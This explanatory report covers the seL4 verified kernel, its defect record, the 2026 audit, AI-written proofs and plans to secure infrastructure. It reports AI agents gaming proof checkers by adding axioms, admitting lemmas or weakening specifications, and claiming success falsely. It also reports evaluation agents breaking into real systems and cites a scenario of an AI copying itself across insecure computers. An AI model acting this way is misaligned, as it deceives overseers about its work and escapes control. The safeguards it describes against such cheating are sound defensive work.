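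An attacker who takes over a Linux guest controls everything inside it, including its kernel. To get further, the attacker needs a bug in the monitor, in seL4 or in a component that accepts the guest's messages. Taking over the monitor gives the attacker only the monitor's capabilities, so it is safer to give each virtual machine its own monitor.

Putting an entire old system into one virtual machine adds little security at first, because its parts can still attack each other. The benefit comes from moving the critical parts out. The engineering company DornerWorks is preparing this kind of gradual move for Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software, a platform from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A satellite operator would start with all the existing flight software in one virtual machine and move its applications out one by one. The software would work at every stage,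 so the operator could launch the satellite before the conversion was complete.

ABB, which makes protection and control systems for energy and transport, is evaluating seL4 for another reason. European rules require timely security updates, but changing certified software is expensive. ABB wants to run the certified control functions on the same machine as less critical services, and update those services without affecting the functions' isolation or timing.

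UNSW's developers have also built a virtual machine monitor for x86 that can run Windows. This could let seL4 systems run much more old software, but seL4 has no isolation theorems on x86, and its virtual machine support there is unverified.

### Verified drivers and LionsOS

Proving a driver correct is harder than proving an ordinary program of the same size, because the proof also needs a model of the device. Many driver bugs break the device's rules, for example by sending commands in the wrong order. Proof engineers would normally take those rules from the manufacturer's datasheet, but Liam Murphy of UNSW points out that datasheets are often incomplete or wrong.

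The company Galois accepted that limitation when it verified an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system. Its engineers had a tight budget, so they kept the C code and used CN, a tool that checks C functions against properties written by the programmer. They built the device model from an Intel datasheet. They also replaced seL4's system calls with stand-ins with minimal specifications, so the result is not formally connected to the kernel's proof.

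Murphy's group avoids datasheets by deriving each device's rules from its circuit design, written in the hardware language Verilog, and proving that the circuit follows them. This also rules out faults in the device's design. The group can do this because it has an open-source RISC-V system, Serengeti, whose designs it can read, but most manufacturers keep theirs secret.

The group is rewriting drivers and other components in Pancake, a low-level language designed to make proofs easier, and uses automatic solvers where possible to reduce the manual work. A team at Lewis & Clark College instead verified existing C code for UDP, a simple network protocol. Fast network code often reaches the same memory through several pointers of different types, so the team had to work out by hand which pointers could overlap. It also rewrote some of the code to simplify the proof.

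Trustworthy Systems plans to use its verified drivers in LionsOS, an operating system for embedded devices that as a whole is far from verified. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2024 Abstracts* (2024), LionsOS is static, so the designer knows all possible components and the connections between them in advance. In November 2025, Trustworthy Systems released a firewall built on LionsOS, with each module in its own address space. The group called the firewall a proof of concept with very limited functionality, and hoped that volunteers would help make it usable on the group's own network.

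### seL4 on CHERI hardware

seL4 and CHERI would cover some of each other's weaknesses. CHERI could prevent memory errors inside a component such as K, and seL4 could give CHERI programs a kernel with better evidence of correctness than any mainstream one. Virtual machine monitors and drivers would benefit most, because they are usually unproved C code that handles hostile input.

Combining seL4 with CHERI would require the kernel to save 128-bit registers and their tags whenever it switched threads, and its proofs would need a model of memory that includes tags. Shared memory is also a problem, because a CHERI capability contains a virtual address, which may refer to different memory in another component's address space. If K left a capability in a page it shared with N, N could load it and gain access to whatever N's own page table has at that address. This could break the barriers between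 compartments inside N, though it would not expose K's memory. The system would therefore have to clear the tags of capabilities that cross between address spaces.

The verified configurations of seL4 do not include CHERI. The Trusted Computing Center of Excellence, a US organisation that promotes verified software, plans to combine seL4, CHERI and the operating-system framework Genode in a reference platform for developers, but there is no combined proof yet.

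### The HACMS trials

Vehicles are a demanding test for such systems because they connect networks to machinery. Heiser (2017), in *The Open-Source seL4 Kernel*, lists attacks on cars by passengers, from nearby vehicles and over the mobile network. He adds that the CAN bus, the shared wiring that carries commands between a car's control units, has no security.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested defences against such attacks in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter, army trucks and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers first moved the helicopter's mission computer software into a virtual machine on seL4, then separated the camera software from the critical functions.

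In 2015, a red team of professional attackers tried to take over the helicopter. They had six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect, and they started with control of one part of the computer system. Kathleen Fisher, who had founded the programme, told *Quanta Magazine* in 2016 that they could not break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation. According to the magazine, they could easily have taken over the helicopter before the changes.

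A second test took place in flight in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

The red team compromised parts of the system in 2017, but attackers who had taken over one part could not reach the controls. That result is more relevant to a defensible boundary than the popular claim that the red team made no progress at all, which is true of the 2015 attempt to break out but not of the trials as a whole.

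The before-and-after comparison is good evidence for the design as a whole, but weaker evidence for the kernel, because HACMS engineers also rewrote other software and protected the vehicles' communications. One team's failure over six weeks also does not rule out undiscovered flaws. In 2026, seL4's developers fixed two defects on 32-bit Arm that had been in every earlier version and so existed during the trials.

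### Seven security defects in two years

The release notes since 2024 give more detail about seL4's weaknesses. The following table lists every defect under the heading "Security-relevant Changes" in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). The Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) has no such heading.

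| Release | Defect | Affected configurations | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | null pointer when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor | multicore Arm with hypervisor mode, unverified | system crash | critical |
| 13.0.0 | cache operation on a page without write permission | 64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, unverified | system crash | critical |
| 13.0.0 | cleared memory stays in the cache and does not reach main memory | some Arm platforms | old data can remain visible | medium |
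| 14.0.0 | wrong records of virtual processors | x86 with virtual machines, unverified | system crash | critical |
| 16.0.0 | cache operation on a page that is no longer mapped | 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, including verified ones | system crash | critical |
| 16.0.0 | mishandled failure to start a virtual machine | x86 with 64-bit guests, unverified | attacker's code runs in kernel mode | critical |
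| 16.0.0 | one thread can overwrite another's value in a processor register | Arm with hypervisor mode, including verified ones | limited loss of integrity | medium |

The most serious defect lets an attacker run code in kernel mode, which removes every barrier on the machine. A guest could exploit it only with help from a malicious monitor. It affected versions 13 to 15, so it existed for about two years after the developers added 64-bit guests.

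The crash on 32-bit Arm says more about the proofs, because it also affected verified configurations. A program could trigger it as follows:

1. It maps a page of memory through a page table.
2. It removes the page table. Its capability to the page is now out of date and still records the old address.
3. It uses this capability to ask the kernel for a cache operation on the page.
4. The kernel does not check whether the page is still mapped. The processor finds no valid translation and raises an exception inside the kernel, which stops the whole system.

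The proof did not expose this defect because it assumes that cache operations work and does not cover how they might fail. The theorem is still true, but that does not help someone whose machine stops. In the earlier example, N could have used the defect to shut down K, which the availability guarantee is supposed to prevent.

The register defect also arose from an assumption, this one about how the kernel switches threads. It affected only guest operating systems and needed precise timing.

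Several of these defects were less dangerous because of how capabilities were distributed. N could cause the crash on 32-bit Arm only if it could map and unmap page tables, or had untyped memory from which to create a thread that could. According to the seL4 Foundation, systems built with Microkit or the older framework CAmkES don't give their components those capabilities. Following the principle of least authority therefore gives some protection even against kernel bugs.

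### Bugs that later proofs exposed

The seL4 Foundation says that extending the proofs to MCS on RISC-V and 64-bit Arm exposed a number of the issues fixed in version 16.0.0, but it does not identify which ones. The MCS fixes in that release include adding information that the kernel had left out of error messages in two places, and adding a missing queue check for when MCS runs virtual machines on Arm.

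Ryan Barry found a subtler bug during the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, and Alison Felizzi found it independently, the seL4 Foundation reports. A monitor could change a virtual processor's timer settings while the physical registers still held the old ones. The kernel sometimes later overwrote the change with the old settings.

These bugs are evidence that the proof process works, because they were in code that people had already reviewed and used. They also suggest that configurations that still have no proof, particularly the multicore kernel, may contain similar bugs. Version 14.0.0 alone fixed several multicore bugs.

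### What the defect record supports

The foundation says nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, and these notes are consistent with that. All seven defects were in unverified configurations or in parts of the kernel that the proofs assume are correct. But the claim covers less than a buyer might expect. The proof leaves out cache management, for example, so the defect with cleared memory doesn't count against it. The foundation itself says this defect breaks functional correctness in one sense, since memory that should be empty may still show old data.

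seL4's seven defects in two years also cannot be compared directly with the roughly ten critical exploits a year for Linux, because Linux does far more and far more people search it for bugs. Outsiders do examine seL4's code. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, reported two potential problems that turned out to be harmless, and the developers tidied them up in version 13.0.0. But the list of defects depends on who looked and where, so its shortness is strong evidence of few defects only if the search was thorough. The foundation also rated the severity of the defects itself.

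### The 2026 audit

A more systematic search followed within three months of version 16.0.0. In its announcement of seL4 17.0.0, the seL4 Foundation says it devoted the release to fixing unverified configurations and auditing code that the proofs do not cover, including such code in verified configurations. It thanks Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, for reporting "a number of these issues" in a constructive and useful way. The release contains security-relevant changes, and the foundation recommends that everyone upgrade.

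The announcement does not specify how many issues Anthropic reported, how severe they were, where in the code they were, or whether an AI model found them. Anthropic does not appear to have published its own account.

AI probably did at least part of the searching, given Anthropic's other work that year. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model unusually good at computer security and a project to use it on critical software. By late May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and identified 6,202 apparent vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90%. None of this establishes how Anthropic searched seL4, and people may have done much of the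 work.

Anthropic has published more about its results on mainstream software. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that an internal model combined flaws in Chrome into an attack that started another program on the computer as soon as a web page loaded. Google assigned 62 vulnerability identifiers to the Chrome findings, 13 of them for escapes from the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain hostile web pages. Chrome is vastly larger than seL4, so the number of findings is a poor basis for comparing their code quality.

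The foundation mentions no defect in seL4's proved code, as one would expect if the proofs are sound. But this is only weak evidence for the proofs, because the audit concentrated on the code outside them. A better test would be to search the proved C code with the same effort. If capable attackers, human or AI, had full access to that code and found no defects, that would independently support the proofs.

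The audit found that code not covered by the proofs still contained security problems after more than a decade of use. The problems extended beyond the kernel, since the new version of Microkit released alongside it also includes security fixes.

Getting these fixes into existing products may be difficult. According to *Releases*, the seL4 Foundation offers bug fixes only for the latest version of the kernel and guarantees working proofs only for released versions. Versions 13 to 17 all contain changes that can require developers to adapt their software. A manufacturer whose devices stay in use for 20 years must therefore keep adapting its software to new versions, pay for support of an old one, or patch the old kernel itself and redo any proofs that the patch breaks.

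## Using AI to write the proofs

A manufacturer that patches a verified kernel also has to repair the proofs that the patch breaks, and few people can do that work. AI may be able to do much of it, because nobody has to trust the author of a machine-checked proof. If a language model writes a false step, the proof assistant's small core rejects it, and only computing time is wasted. AI-written code without a proof has no comparable safeguard, since it can pass every test and still fail in a case that nobody tried.

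### From a goal to a proof

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built a system that searches for proofs of seL4's theorems. One of their examples is about the operation that swaps the capabilities in two slots. The theorem has the form

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\},$$

which means that if $P$ holds before the code $C$ runs, $Q$ holds afterwards. Here $C$ is the swap. $P$ requires both capabilities to be valid and the kernel to have no dangling pointers, which are pointers to objects that no longer exist. $Q$ is that there are still none. The human proof uses tactics, commands that transform the goal. One tactic replaces the name of the swap with its definition. Another works backwards through that definition, using an existing lemma about writing a single capability, until nothing is left to prove.

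The system looks for such a sequence of tactics as follows:

1. Isabelle supplies the current goal and the assumptions available for proving it.
2. A language model proposes 128 possible next steps. The researchers had trained it on about 182,000 pairs of goals and next steps from existing seL4 proofs.
3. Isabelle tries each step and returns either a new goal or an error message.
4. The system tries to repair the rejected steps. If a step names a lemma that doesn't exist, the system retrieves the 128 lemmas most relevant to the goal and substitutes those with the most similar names. If the tactic doesn't fit the goal, it tries the same lemmas with 12 common tactics.
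5. It discards goals that duplicate earlier ones, and goals for which automatic tools find a counterexample, since nobody could prove those.
6. It picks up to five of the most promising remaining goals and starts again from each.

The score of a goal reached after $L$ steps is, in essence,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to step $a_t$ when the goal was $s_t$. Dividing by $L$ reduces the bias against long proofs.

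If the search fails, the system passes the 16 best goals to Sledgehammer, a tool that comes with Isabelle. Sledgehammer selects lemmas that look relevant, sends them with the goal to several automatic provers, and tries to turn any answer into a proof that Isabelle can check.

Most of the proof steps the model proposes are useless. For one theorem about overflow in signed addition, it proposed 8,445 steps, and filtering removed about three quarters of the resulting goals. On 241 theorems that the system failed to prove, Isabelle rejected 70% of the 7.77 million steps attempted, most often because the step referred to a lemma that does not exist.

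In *IsabeLLM* (2026), a language model drafts a whole proof, Sledgehammer tries to fill in the lines that fail, and the remaining errors go back to the model.

### Results on seL4's own theorems

Early methods asked a language model for a complete proof. Selene gave GPT-4 the theorem with some examples, and FVEL used a smaller model trained on seL4 proofs. In tests by He and colleagues on the same theorems, both did much worse than Sledgehammer, which uses no language model.

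*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal, which also writes the whole proof at once. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of how it changes the goal. They also gave it the definitions and lemmas needed for each theorem. On a subset of 105 theorems, the original model proved 1. It proved 24 with the training alone, 6 with the supplied lemmas alone, and 57 with both.

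| Method | How it works | Theorems tested | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, with GPT-4 | whole proof from a prompt | 340 selected | 27.06% |
| Selene, with GPT-4o | the same | He and colleagues' test set | 5.6% |
| FVEL | whole proof, specially trained model | He and colleagues' test set | 7.8% |
| Sledgehammer | automatic provers only | He and colleagues' test set | 40.3% |
| AutoReal | whole proof, up to 256 attempts | 660 from ten parts of the project | 51.67% |
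| He and colleagues | step-by-step search, then Sledgehammer | about 2,800 | 77.6% |

He and colleagues also report 2,167 theorems solved and 692 unsolved, which would give 76%, so the last figure may be slightly too high.

The two results for Selene show how much the choice of theorems matters. AutoReal's score is not directly comparable with the 77.6% either, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the lemmas used in the human proof, whereas He and colleagues' system had to find them. But much of He and colleagues' test set was a random sample from the whole project, so the model had trained on closely related theorems. Its success rate was 69.8% on parts of seL4 that were absent from its training data. *PROMISE* (2026) uses another set, of 223 theorems, and counts a proof only if the whole file of theorems still builds with it.

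These percentages also count a one-line proof the same as a long one. AutoReal's 341 successful proofs contained only 670 steps, about two each. It proved 72% of the theorems in one file about system descriptions, but only 28% in a file about the refinement from design to C code. The system built by He and colleagues proved about a fifth of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The human proofs of all the theorems it proved made up 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test.

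The 36.2% figure is a better guide to the labour saved than He and colleagues' estimate that their system reduces experts' proof-writing effort by 79.8%. Their estimate is an average over theorems, and nearly all of the reduction comes from theorems the system proved without help. Supplying the first half of each human proof raised the success rate only from 77.6% to 79.2%, so the system could do little with the hard theorems even when an expert had started them.

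### Reproving old lemmas and inventing new ones

In all these tests, people had already decided what to prove and had divided the work into lemmas. Nearly all the statements were known to be true, and the facts needed to prove them were in the library. An engineer verifying new code has none of this. In seL4's first refinement stage, the invariants took most of the effort.

In the earlier example of reusing memory, the theorem that retyping is safe depends on the invariant that every reference from one kernel object to another has a matching reference back. Without that invariant, the theorem would not follow from the available lemmas, so no search through proof steps could prove it. Someone would first have to invent the invariant and then show that every kernel operation preserves it.

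*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) suggests that AI can also prove more when it has a closely related proof to use as a template. seL4's proof library contains many such templates, but there may be none for a new kind of program.

### Agents on larger projects

The best results of 2026 come from coding agents, in which a language model edits files, runs commands and responds to the output. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.7 model, one lemma at a time and up to 30 attempts at each. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a framework in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) for proofs about concurrent programs. It also proved all 318 lemmas in another library, where earlier AI systems had proved about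 one in eight.

These lemmas already had published proofs, which the model may have seen in training. But the result suggests that 77.6% is no longer a good estimate of what AI could do on seL4. He and colleagues used small models and left agents based on leading models to future work.

Other researchers have asked AI to write the program as well as the proof. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe a system that met all seven of their specifications for distributed databases. Each took an average of 6.8 hours, which they estimate is about 200 times faster than experts, and cost $106 on average. Standard coding agents met only two. In the benchmark *Vero* (2026), agents must also build whole verified programs, and only complete successes count. An agent could earn a partial score from easy specifications, and a missing proof may mean that the code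 is wrong.

The most relevant result for secure boundaries is Kaashoek and Zeldovich's (2026) proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and was not designed for verification. Using many Claude Code agents in parallel, the two researchers built their proof framework and completed the proof in 102 days. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

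The proof covers several things that seL4's proofs leave out. xv6 runs on several cores, has its own file system and disk driver, and accepts interrupts while the kernel is running. The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, running on the official RISC-V definition combined with the researchers' own model of memory and devices. It therefore includes the boot and assembly code and doesn't depend on the compiler. It also shows that hostile programs cannot corrupt the kernel, whatever instructions they run.

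But the theorem doesn't rule out one program learning another's data, and it doesn't guarantee that any program makes progress. seL4 still has the stronger confidentiality result.

The agents also needed a lot of direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the plan and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The agents kept shared notes, including a list of failed approaches to avoid. The project is good evidence that AI can do most of the detailed proof work for a new kernel theorem, but not that it could have planned the proof alone.

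### What cheaper proofs would bring within reach

seL4's first correctness proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C, or 1.3 person-years per thousand lines. If both researchers worked full time on xv6 for 102 days, they spent about 0.56 person-years, or 0.08 per thousand lines. That is about 15 times less human labour per line than for seL4, or 28 times less if seL4's total includes the tools and libraries its team had to build.

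This comparison is rough, because it leaves out the cost of running the agents and the two theorems cover different properties. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could also build on Iris, which others had spent a decade developing. Still, a tenfold reduction in human labour looks plausible when experts verify a small kernel.

For a project like seL4, a tenfold reduction in proof effort would remove most of the extra work of verification. The proof took 11 person-years, and designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. With a tenth of the proof effort, the total would be 3.3 person-years, less than the 4 predicted for ordinary software of that size. A hundredfold reduction would lower the total only to 2.3.

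Maintenance would also take less work. Repairing the proofs after reply capabilities were added took one person-year. At a tenth of the effort, it would take about five person-weeks.

The cost of verifying larger programs is harder to predict. Heiser states that effort, like the length of proofs, grows with the square of the specification's size. The table extrapolates from seL4, assuming that specifications grow in proportion to code. The lower figure in each cell applies if cost is proportional to size, and the higher one if cost grows with the square of size.

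| Size of program | Person-years at seL4's cost | Ten times cheaper | A hundred times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 13–15 | 1.3–1.5 | 0.13–0.15 |
| 100,000 lines | 130–1,500 | 13–150 | 1.3–15 |
| 20 million lines (Linux) | 26,000–61 million | 2,600–6.1 million | 260–610,000 |

If proofs became a hundred times cheaper, an ordinary company could afford to verify a program of 100,000 lines. If the quadratic rule holds, it still could not afford to verify Linux, and making proofs $r$ times cheaper would increase the size of program that a fixed budget can cover by a factor of only $\sqrt{r}$.

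Dividing a program into modules can help as much as cheaper proofs. If engineers split a specification of size $n$ into $k$ equal modules and verify each separately, the cost falls from $n^2$ to

$$k\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{k}.$$

Suppose an operating system consists of 20 components of 500 lines each. At seL4's level of effort, the quadratic rule gives 15 person-years to verify all 10,000 lines as one program and about nine person-months to verify the 20 components separately. If proofs also took a tenth of the effort, the separate components would take about four person-weeks. Heiser calls the formula highly optimistic, because dividing a program almost always makes the total specification longer.

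The approach suits LionsOS, the seL4-based operating system described earlier, because most of its components have fewer than 500 lines and seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. It does not suit seL4 itself, because the kernel's functions depend heavily on each other. AI-written proofs may therefore first be useful for verifying drivers and network components, which people now have to isolate because they cannot trust them.

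AI-written proofs are also long. The xv6 development has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 in seL4's original proof. The ratio is higher partly because the xv6 development works at the level of machine code and includes several user programs. People don't have to read these lines, but computers have to recheck them after changes, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich watch the checking time closely because it slows down further work.

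### What the checker cannot catch

A proof checker cannot check whether the specification is what people wanted. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proofs. Two components had errors even though they passed every proof the tools required. An encoder for cryptography meant to resist quantum computers was correct for only one set of parameters, and another component derived a key with parts in the wrong order.

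If AI writes the specification too, such errors may become more common, because a model can weaken the statement in order to finish the proof. A dishonest model could also exploit anything the specification leaves open, such as the scheduler's free choice of thread in seL4's original specification.

A kernel can also satisfy a theorem without doing anything useful. The xv6 theorem implies that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may output only those words or one of a few listed errors. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran the system in an emulator and confirmed that it does print the words.

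They also tested the hardware model, because the proof applies to real hardware only if the model matches it. They ran short programs on an emulator, a commercial RISC-V board and a simulated processor, then proved that the model allows each result they observed. Where the model leaves an operation undefined, any result passes the test, but the main proof shows that xv6 never uses such an operation. The project also exposed an error in the official RISC-V definition, which other proofs may rely on too.

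A short final theorem is easier for people to check. The xv6 project has many intermediate specifications, but a mistake in one of them cannot make the final theorem false. It can only prevent the agents from completing the proof. People therefore need to read the final statement and the hardware model most carefully.

INSPECTA is a project led by Collins Aerospace to build development tools for seL4 systems. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit programme, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes how its agents write system models, code, tests and proofs, while people step in at set points to guide the design, specify and validate properties, and audit the results. The tools use the same contract for each component in proofs, automated tests and runtime checks, so a test can reveal a contract that doesn't match what the engineers intended, even if the code satisfies it.

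An agent can also cheat. Proof assistants let users add axioms or mark a lemma as admitted without proof, which is useful during development. An agent told to prove a difficult lemma could declare it an axiom, or delete it, and the rest of the file would still pass the checker. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports a case in which an agent got around a weak check and claimed success.

Kan and colleagues guarded against this with a program that blocks any edit containing an added axiom or an admitted proof. After each round, it also confirms that every target lemma is still there and unchanged. In the xv6 project, an automatic job regularly rechecks the proofs and lists every axiom the final theorem depends on. These safeguards work only if the agent cannot change them.

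A flaw in the checker's core would be harder to notice. The risk is small, but AI may increase it. On one test set, a system built by He and colleagues tried about 32,000 steps for each theorem it failed to prove. If the core wrongly accepted some unusual step, a search that large would be more likely than a person to try it, and the faulty proof would be counted as a success.

The best remedy is to check the result with different software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have ported their whole development from Rocq to Lean, a proof assistant with a separate core, and the two are unlikely to accept the same false theorem. The port relies on a tool that translates the RISC-V definition into Lean, and the project exposed a bug in that tool as well. A second checker also does not protect against a wrong specification, because both versions would contain the same mistake.

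## Proposals to secure infrastructure before superintelligence

If AI makes proofs cheap, engineers could use them to rebuild the software that runs power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure. Several researchers and public programmes want to do this before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Their plans differ, but most rest on five premises:

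1. AI will find most of the exploitable flaws in existing software.
2. Proofs can exclude whole classes of flaws.
3. AI will make such proofs affordable.
4. People can replace enough vulnerable systems in time.
5. The new systems will hold against an attacker far more capable than any today.

The plan can succeed in part. If replacement is too slow, for example, proofs could still protect a few vital machines.

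### Who proposes what

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argue in *Gaming the Future* that a world safe from AI must first be safe from cyberwar. They quote a scenario in which an AI hides copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, and uses them to steal money and blackmail people. Human criminals can already do all of this, so the same defences would help against both. Their earlier paper, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argues that locking up the first such AI would not be enough, because knowledge of how to build one would spread and somebody would release another. Only rules enforced by other computers would then restrain it, and those computers would have to be secure to enforce them.

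The three authors propose replacing existing software through a "genetic takeover", a term from biology for a new system growing inside an old one, competing there, and eventually making it obsolete. They don't expect anyone to scrap the existing software, which supports an industry worth trillions of dollars. Personal computers displaced mainframes through this kind of takeover. The authors also point to earthquake codes, which let owners reinforce old buildings gradually, as they renovate. They name one urgent task, moving the US electricity grid's software to capabilities.

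*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes much further. It proposes that powerful computers run only programs with a machine-checkable proof that they obey agreed safety rules. Secure hardware in drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would run similar checks before each physical action. If a terrorist tried to use AI to design and spread a virus, these checks would block every stage, from running the design program to flying the drone. The proposal would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then extend to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

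The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that people can verify. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this now looks less likely. ARIA has therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has moved £18 million from training AI models to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce proofs. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

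With this change, the plan needs less cooperation. A gatekeeper works only if everyone with powerful AI accepts it, but a verified water controller protects its owner even if other countries and companies do nothing.

The non-profit Atlas Computing wants tools that turn plain language into specifications, help people compare them, and generate programs with proofs. When a program's dependencies change, the tools would regenerate it from its existing specification. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* describes the organisation's role as supporting research, helping researchers found companies, and attracting money and people to the field.

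DARPA, which ran the HACMS trials, now runs PROVERS, a programme that aims to let software engineers who aren't proof experts build and maintain verified systems. PROVERS includes INSPECTA, the project for seL4 development tools.

### Claims that make the foundations look too ready

*Gaming the Future* overstates how close secure foundations are to completion. It says that CHERI "is shipping in recent ARM chips", but Arm's only known processor with CHERI is the experimental Morello. The book also credits seL4 with a proof of "end-to-end security", but the proofs cover only some configurations, and even the confidentiality theorem leaves out timing.

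The book also treats a red team's failure as strong evidence that seL4 itself is correct, although the HACMS trials tested whole vehicles. These corrections don't refute the book's strategy, but they mean that more of the work remains to be done.

### How many flaws AI will find

The three authors wrote in 2022 that AI could already carry out a coordinated attack without waiting for human experts to find the flaws. Their main evidence was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final took place in 2016, in which programs found and exploited flaws by themselves. The contest was weak support for a claim about real infrastructure, because the software under attack ran on an operating system that the organisers had deliberately simplified.

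The evidence from 2026 is much stronger:

- Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.
- Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of open-source programming languages, describes a similar change in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit programme. In early 2025, AI reports about code were an annoyance. A year later, they were revealing critical vulnerabilities.
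- Galois also reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water system of the Monterrey area, home to more than five million people.
- In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Monterrey intrusion was only an attempt, and Galois sells verification, so it has an interest in alarming its readers.

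None of this shows that AI will find *most* flaws, because nobody knows how many remain. Firefox might have had 500 serious bugs or 5,000. But an attacker doesn't need most of them. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and an attacker has an even chance of finding each one that defenders leave. If defenders fix 95, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the other five is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%.$$

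Even if defenders fix 99, the chance is still 50%.

Real defenders may do better than this. They can run the same AI models as the attackers, and models tend to find the same bugs, so defenders who search first can fix many of the bugs attackers would have found. Those defending their own software also have the source code and can search it before release. But programmers keep adding new code, and, as Atlas Computing points out, a fix helps only once users have installed it. A water plant may wait months for a quiet period to update its machines.

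### What proofs add to patching

A proof removes the need to find each flaw separately. If a proof shows that a program never writes outside its buffers, attackers have no such overflows to find. Galois therefore calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need". That is true only of the property proved, in the code and configuration that the proof covers. seL4 needed security fixes in 2026 for code and assumptions outside its proofs.

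Formal verification is most useful where people can state exactly what they want, such as that a cryptographic function returns the value of a formula or that a parser never reads past the end of its input. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives an example from TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects much of the web. Formal analysis of a draft exposed an attack that let an outsider impersonate a client, so the designers could remove the flaw before finishing the standard.

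For a web browser, by contrast, nobody can list every behaviour that users might want. Specifications of simpler software contain mistakes too. The same article cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business. Proofs about code also don't prevent an administrator from choosing a weak password or giving a component too much authority.

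### How much software the proofs could cover

The saving in human labour on the xv6 kernel suggests that AI can make proofs about small systems practical, but infrastructure also runs on large ones. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* applies the quadratic rule for proof effort, using seL4's 20 person-years as the baseline. By this estimate, a program of 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years even if AI made the work ten times faster, or five years for a team of 40.

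The article expects a speed-up of three to ten times over the next few years and recommends targets well below 500,000 lines. Its candidates include:

- SQLite, a database in most phones and browsers, with 156,000 lines
- libcurl, which transfers data over the internet in billions of devices, with 149,000 lines
- KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines for many cloud companies, with 150,000 lines
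- Firecracker, which separates the programs of Amazon's cloud customers, with 50,000 lines

The xv6 result suggests that ten times may be too low, at least for small kernels. Modular designs also avoid much of the quadratic growth. But these programs were not designed for proof, and their developers change them often.

Governments and banks still depend on old programs in COBOL, a language with many incompatible versions. Proving a program correct requires an exact definition of what each statement in it means, and an attempt in the 1990s to write such a definition for COBOL covered only about 40% of the language. AI could translate the programs into a newer language, but nobody could prove the translation correct without a definition of the original.

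The amount of software to verify is also growing. Ammann says that AI agents can now write more code in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to check it has lagged behind. In principle, the same agents can write the proofs. ARIA wants to replace tools built for one person at a time with a shared database that many agents can use at once. The database would reject any theorem submitted without a valid proof, and it would keep failed attempts so other agents could learn from them.

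Ammann concedes that this approach still depends partly on the AI being reliable and well-behaved. A checker can reject a false proof from a hostile model, but people also rely on AI to help write specifications and flag doubtful assumptions. She leaves open whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Whether replacement can finish in time

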